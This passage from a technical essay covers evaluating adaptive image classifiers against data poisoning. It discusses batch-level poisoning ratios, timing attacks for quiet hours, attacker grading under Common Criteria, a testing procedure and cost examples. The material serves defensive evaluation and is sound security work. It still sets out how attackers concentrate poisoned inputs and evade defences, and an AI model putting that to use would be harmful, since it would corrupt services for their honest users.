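| | Quiet hour | Busy hour |
|---|---|---|
| Honest images per minute | 10 | 150 |
| Time to fill a batch under attack | 16 minutes | 64 seconds |
| Attacker's images per minute | 2.5 | 37.5 |
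| Accounts needed | 3 | 38 |

The attacker sends 150 images during the quiet hour, which is 20% of that hour's traffic but only 0.15% of the day's total. An operator who checks only the daily figure would see almost no sign of the attack. If the same images were spread evenly over the day, they would average 0.3 per batch.

The harm is just as concentrated. If the attack raised benign error by 17 points, as insiders did in Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C experiment at a 20% ratio, the model would make about 100 extra mistakes on the 600 honest images in that hour. Averaged over the day, error would rise by only 0.1 points. But the extra mistakes would all affect people who used the service in that hour, and an attacker targeting a particular customer may know when that customer uses it.

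The operator can remove the advantage of the quiet hour by limiting each account to one image per batch instead of one per minute. An attacker then needs 40 accounts to get 40 poisoned images into a batch, whatever the time of day. The operator can also collect images over several hours and shuffle them before forming batches, which dilutes a burst of poisoned images to its share of all the images collected. This only suits services whose users can wait.

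Limits per account depend on how well a service controls the opening of accounts. Bursztein reports that widespread rate limiting has created an active black market in accounts and internet addresses, and that attackers also use hijacked computers to spread out their requests. He recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving each further example from the same user less weight. Under such rules, attackers who want more influence need more identities, which usually costs more than sending more data. The rules would not have stopped the hijacked webmail accounts of 2011 if each account cast only a few votes.

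For systems that retrain at intervals, Bursztein also advises running the new model alongside the old one before release and testing it on a fixed set of examples that it must get right. A model that updates after every batch leaves no time for these checks, so its operator would have to filter inputs before they reach the network and affect the batch statistics.

Heavy honest traffic protects a busy service better than any of these rules, but a small service lacks that protection. If a specialised medical classifier receives 190 scans a day and adapts to them as a single batch, an attacker who adds ten scans controls 5% of the batch. The attacker would need access to the hospital's systems, so the main protection there is restricting who can submit data.

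### Attacks that leave no public record

The known cases come from organisations that noticed an attack and chose to disclose it. A crude campaign against a spam filter produces a visible surge of reports, but targeted attacks are much harder to notice, so the public record leans towards large, clumsy attacks. Companies also have commercial reasons not to disclose the attacks they detect.

Surveys do little to fill this gap. Grosse and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to notice an attack, but the answers clustered too closely around the middle of the scale to be useful. Grosse and colleagues also mention that an earlier industry survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), reported real cases of poisoning, though such surveys can only count attacks that somebody recognised.

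Carlini and colleagues looked for traces of attacks by searching two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one in CC-3M, whose new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they could examine only a few thousand of the roughly 4 million domains that hosted at least one changed image. The search would also have missed an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain.

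The absence of known attacks on test-time adaptation is weak evidence about how often they happen. Suppose attackers had hit 20 operators, and each victim had a 10% chance of both noticing and publishing. The chance of no public report would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If each victim's chance were 2%, it would be about 67%. Nobody has measured the real detection rate, and there is no public count of systems that adapt this way.

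## Setting the threat level for a security evaluation

Nobody knows how often attackers poison adaptive models, so evaluators can't base test conditions on past attacks. They have to decide how much data, knowledge, access and time to give the attacker, and that decision can determine the result. Security researchers have argued about such decisions for years, mostly in work on evasion, where an attacker alters an input to fool a fixed model. Most of their arguments also apply to poisoning.

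### The case for the strongest plausible attacker

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that evaluators should test a defence against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything except its key is public. Methods leak, and many adaptive models start from public code and weights.

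Defenders may still keep a small secret if they can easily replace it and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. The live parameters of an adaptive model don't meet the second condition, at least when the service returns probabilities, as Su and colleagues showed with a substitute model. A random assignment of images to batches meets both conditions, because the service draws a new one each time. An evaluator should therefore assume that the attacker knows the service shuffles its inputs but doesn't know the resulting order.

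A deliberate search also finds failures that random testing misses. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, as Carlini and colleagues point out, but an attacker who looks for it may find it quickly.

The history of the field supports this position. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 published defences whose designers had already attacked them with full knowledge of how they worked. No single strategy would have beaten all 13. Poisoning attacks have kept improving too, as the results of Lu and colleagues and of Su and colleagues showed, so an evaluator who used only the older attacks would have passed models that the newer ones break.

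Carlini and colleagues don't want to give the attacker unlimited power. An attacker who can flip bits in the model's memory can defeat any defence, so testing against them is pointless. They also accept that a test should depend on its purpose, and that a spam filter outsiders can't inspect needs a different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system.

### The case for realistic attackers

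Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complain that most papers on defences against small image changes study "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They argue that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons must give at least one convincing example of an attacker who would follow those rules. One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past a copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers accept obvious changes as long as they can follow the fight. A defence that only stops invisible changes would not stop these methods.

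Poisoning passes their test in at least one case. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes an incident at VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service that kept learning from new submissions. Someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family so that the service would misclassify it. The motive is easy to understand, unlike the motives for most published attacks on image classifiers.

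*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a 2023 review, makes that complaint at length. It examined supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from a public catalogue called MITRE ATLAS. In some cases, a successful attack would not have given a real attacker what they wanted. In others, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would have a reason to attack it.

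Apruzzese and colleagues studied what attackers actually do and summarized it in the title of a 2023 paper, "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that the group could not identify any attacker who computed gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe one of the group's cases, a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it, using simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. But a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been in that sample, so the case provides little evidence about the most skilled attackers.

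*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker without gradients could get similar results by making random changes, keeping whichever works best and repeating the process. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

Overestimating the threat can also lead to unnecessary defences, which cost money and often reduce accuracy. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most defences against gradient-based attacks have little benefit in network intrusion detection, where attackers can neither see the model's gradients nor query it. That argument is weaker for an image service that adapts a public model and answers anyone's queries.

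### Bounds and forecasts

The two camps are mostly answering different questions. Carlini and colleagues ask how bad the damage could get, which gives an upper bound, while Gilmer and colleagues forecast how bad it is likely to get in some real setting. Treating the bound as a forecast, or the forecast as a bound, causes problems. Wu and colleagues showed what a well-informed insider could do. Su and colleagues said that earlier work overstated the risk, but their claim was about likely attackers, so both can be right.

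Attack experiments don't provide an upper bound on damage either, since each one measures only the best attack that somebody thought of. How informative a result is therefore depends on how strong the attacker was. TENT's 62.2% error at a 20% ratio is a serious warning because even an outsider could cause it. CoTTA's small losses in the same study are only mildly reassuring, because the attacker lacked several advantages that a real one might have.

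A realistic attacker can be stronger than one limited to small pixel changes. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers who must make an invisible change to a given image from those who can submit any image that looks genuine, or any image at all. Most limits on pixel changes assume the first kind of attacker, but people who poison an adaptive model usually send their own pictures, so a realistic evaluation would often remove the limit.

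### Grading attackers by effort

Under Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, evaluators rate the effort an attack takes by adding up scores for five factors. A total of 0–9 is Basic, 10–13 Enhanced-Basic, 14–19 Moderate, 20–24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High.

The table applies this system to two attackers from the earlier experiments. The scores are illustrative, and another evaluator could reasonably choose different ones.

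| Factor | Range of points | Insider who sees live parameters and other users' images | Outsider with a copy of the public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 2 (up to two weeks) | 2 (up to two weeks) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several kinds of expert) | 6 (expert) | 6 (expert) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to very few people) | 11 | 0 |
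| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult) | 1 (less than a day of access) | 4 (less than a month of access) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made kinds) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 20 (High) | 12 (Enhanced-Basic) |

A product's security depends on the easiest attack that breaks it. An operator who tests TENT only against the insider might conclude that breaking it takes High effort, although the outsider can do it with much less. By these scores, TENT would resist only Basic attackers.

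Evaluators can also use the points to measure how much a countermeasure helps. Common Criteria counts a network of hundreds of linked computers as specialised equipment, which scores 4. If limits on each account force the outsider to rent such a network, the total rises to 16, which is rated Moderate.

Grades go out of date as attacks become easier to repeat. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026) compares the two systems and shows that the smartcard scheme scores finding an attack separately from repeating it. This distinction matters for poisoning because researchers often publish their code. With working code, the outsider might need only a day and moderate skill, and the total would fall from 12 to 7, which is Basic. An evaluator should therefore date each grade and revise it when somebody releases a tool.

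The system has other limits. Common Criteria says that the values are "not mathematically proven" and that evaluators may have to adjust them for a particular technology. The total measures the effort an attack requires, not its likelihood, and the methodology says that an attacker's motivation is hard to convert into a probability of attack except at the extremes. A pass at one level is also weak evidence of resistance to much stronger attackers. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from Sweden's defence procurement agency, FMV, explains that an evaluation against Basic attackers doesn't consider attacks that need Moderate effort or more.

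For adaptive models, the biggest gap is that none of the five factors measures the share of the data that is poisoned. The system also treats an attack as either a success or a failure, while the damage from poisoning varies with that share. An evaluator can get around both problems by grading the effort needed to reach each point on the damage curve. For example, a 2-point rise in error might take Basic effort and a 15-point rise Moderate effort.

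### What the NIST taxonomy adds

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Attackers of classifiers and other predictive systems aim to make the system unusable (an availability breakdown), make it give particular wrong results (an integrity violation), or extract private information. Indiscriminate attacks on an adaptive model aim for an availability breakdown, and targeted attacks aim for an integrity violation. Vassilev and colleagues describe white-box tests as a check against worst-case attackers, and attacks that need no knowledge of the system as the most practical.

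Test-time adaptation fits awkwardly into this taxonomy, which places poisoning in the training stage, where the attacker controls training data, and treats query access as a separate capability that users have once the model is finished. But anyone who can query an adaptive model can also supply training data. An evaluator who applies the taxonomy mechanically could record "query access only" and never test for poisoning.

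Vassilev and colleagues also note that operators can usually detect availability attacks by watching accuracy and similar measures. An adaptive model works on unlabelled inputs, so its operator has to pay someone to label a sample before measuring accuracy. This need not cost much, because 500 randomly chosen images a day would give an estimate of the error rate with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which would make a rise from 10.7% to 15.7% easy to see.

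The taxonomy doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application, and it deliberately excludes how organisations should decide whether to use a system. It therefore doesn't give evaluators a suitable poisoning ratio. Researchers who needed a ratio have mostly assumed one, as Shejwalkar and colleagues did with 0.1% of clients. Vassilev and colleagues mention an intrusion detector whose designers assumed that less than 2% of the data was malicious. Neither number necessarily applies to a different service, which is a good reason to test a range.

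### A procedure for testing an adaptive model

The following steps give results that readers from either camp can use:

1. **Name the pool.** State whether the ratio refers to a batch, a period of traffic or a whole stream, and how the service fills its batches. Give the number of poisoned samples as well as their share.
2. **Start from one poisoned sample and work upward.** With batches of 200, suitable numbers are 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40, which is 0.5% to 20%. Use the same benign images with and without the attack, because the effect at the low end is easy to lose in noise. On one CIFAR-10-C corruption, with 50 batches and 10.7% error, the difference between two unrelated runs has a standard error of about 0.4 points. A single poisoned image per batch might do about that much damage.
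3. **Vary knowledge, the pixel limit and persistence separately.** Knowledge can range from live parameters and other users' images down to nothing but the service's replies. The pixel limit should include "none" and whatever the operator's own inspection lets through. For persistence, poison a single batch, a short burst and every batch, then count how many clean batches the model needs to recover.
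4. **Turn on the defences that the operator would really use, and tell the attacker about them.** Resets, account limits and shuffling all belong in the test.
5. **Report the whole curve.** Plot benign error against the ratio for each attacker, next to the same model without an attack and a model that never adapts.
6. **Weigh each point.** For each one, ask what an attacker would have to do to get that share of the data, and what the extra errors would cost.

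Six ratios and three levels each of knowledge, pixel limit and persistence make 162 combinations. Testing a reference attacker at every ratio, and changing only one of the other three settings at a time, takes 42 runs. This smaller set misses interactions among those three settings, and settings can interact. In tests by Wu and colleagues, hiding the other users' images mattered far more at a 2.5% ratio than at 5%. The evaluator should therefore add a few runs for combinations that a likely attacker would have, such as an outsider with a public model, no pixel limit and a month of access.

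Step 4 is the easiest to do badly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it. If the designer changes the defence, the evaluator has to build a new attack. Running existing attacks with their default settings doesn't count, and neither does optimising through a defence that happens to obstruct the optimiser. Median batch normalisation looked strong until two groups prepared their images on an ordinary model instead. An evaluator should try preparing images both through the defence and on an ordinary model, and report whichever attack does more harm.

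The same paper recommends running many attacks and counting the most effective one for each image. This suits evasion, where the attacker can treat each image separately, but a poisoner has to choose one set of poisoned images that affects the whole batch. If one attack fools half of the benign images and another fools the other half, counting per image gives a 100% success rate, even though each attack achieves only 50%. For poisoning, the evaluator should instead count the most damaging attack for each batch, or for each stream if the model carries changes forward.

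### A worked example with a million predictions a day

Suppose a service makes a million predictions a day and an attacker supplies the same share of every batch. The scenario is hypothetical, but the increases in error are close to those that insiders caused in lab experiments. The first row resembles the results on CIFAR-10-C, and the other two resemble those on ImageNet-C.

| Poisoned share | Rise in benign error (points) | Poisoned requests | Extra errors on honest requests | Extra errors per poisoned request |
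|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.13 | 50,000 | about 48,700 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 19.2 | 50,000 | about 182,000 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 31.2 | 100,000 | about 281,000 | 2.8 |

The first row comes from multiplying 950,000 honest requests by 0.0513. The middle row shows that the model and the benchmark, rather than the doubling of the poison, account for most of the almost threefold difference in harm per poisoned request.

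Under a limit of 100 queries per account per day, the attacker would need 500 accounts for a 5% share and 1,000 for 10%.

Now suppose the service tags holiday photos. If a wrong tag costs the company one cent in lost goodwill, a day under attack costs $487 in the first row and about $2,800 in the last. If attacks happen one day in 100, the average loss is between $5 and $28 a day. Identity checks that cost $1,000 a day would be a waste of money. The company can also keep the photos, reset the model after an attack and tag the photos again.

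Suppose instead that the service sorts medical scans by urgency, and that one in every 1,000 extra errors delays urgent treatment. A day under attack then delays treatment for about 49 patients in the first row and 281 in the last. If attacks happen one day in 100, that averages one patient every two days in the first row and nearly three a day in the last, and the checks are clearly worth $1,000 a day. If attacks happen only one day in 10,000, the checks prevent about two delays a year in the first row, at roughly $200,000 each. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is worth paying, so even for medical triage the decision depends partly on how often attacks are expected.

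The harm of each error matters less when a defence reduces accuracy instead of costing money. On ImageNet-C, median batch normalisation added three points of error with no attacker present, which would be 30,000 extra errors every day. Even if it stopped the attack in the last row completely, it would reduce total errors only if attacks happened on more than about one day in nine. That threshold is the same for photos and scans if every error does the same harm. Errors in a hospital may not, because staff who recheck doubtful cases might catch most errors on an ordinary day but fall far behind when there are 281,000 more.

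The operator also has to decide whether to adapt the model. In the setting of the last row, adaptation removed about 12 points of error without an attack, or 120,000 errors a day. On a day with an attack, the adapted model would make about 173,000 more errors than a frozen one. On average, adaptation still reduces errors unless attacks happen on more than about 40% of days. A photo service could accept that risk. A triage service probably shouldn't, because the extra errors would be concentrated among patients whose scans were processed on the few days with attacks. It would do better to freeze the model until it has restricted who can submit scans and put scans from different sources in separate batches.

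### Why a targeted attack needs its own test

None of those totals would reveal a targeted attack. Wu and colleagues used ten malicious images to control one chosen result on ImageNet-C. Ten images would be 0.001% of the hypothetical service's daily requests, and the attack would add one error per million requests, which is too small a change to see on a curve of benign error.

A targeted test therefore has to use the batch as the pool and measure how often the chosen inputs get the attacker's label, as well as how often the model gives that label without an attack. The evaluator should choose the inputs by how much harm a mistake would do. In triage, the dangerous error is marking an urgent scan as routine, while the opposite mistake mostly wastes a doctor's time. For holiday photos, one wrong tag hardly matters unless the company also uses the tags to decide which pictures to block.

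An evaluation should include both attacks on a whole class and triggered attacks like those in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, because a monitor that detects class-wide attacks can miss triggered ones.

Some attacks fall in between, such as the poisoning Vassilev and colleagues describe that harms one subpopulation and takes more poisoned samples the larger the group is. In triage, the group might be every patient scanned on one type of machine. If that type produces 2% of the scans and error on them rises by 50 percentage points, average error rises by only one point. The 500 labelled images a day that would expose an indiscriminate attack include about ten from this group, too few to measure its error rate well on any single day. The operator would have to label more scans from each type of machine, or combine several days of labels before checking each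 type separately.
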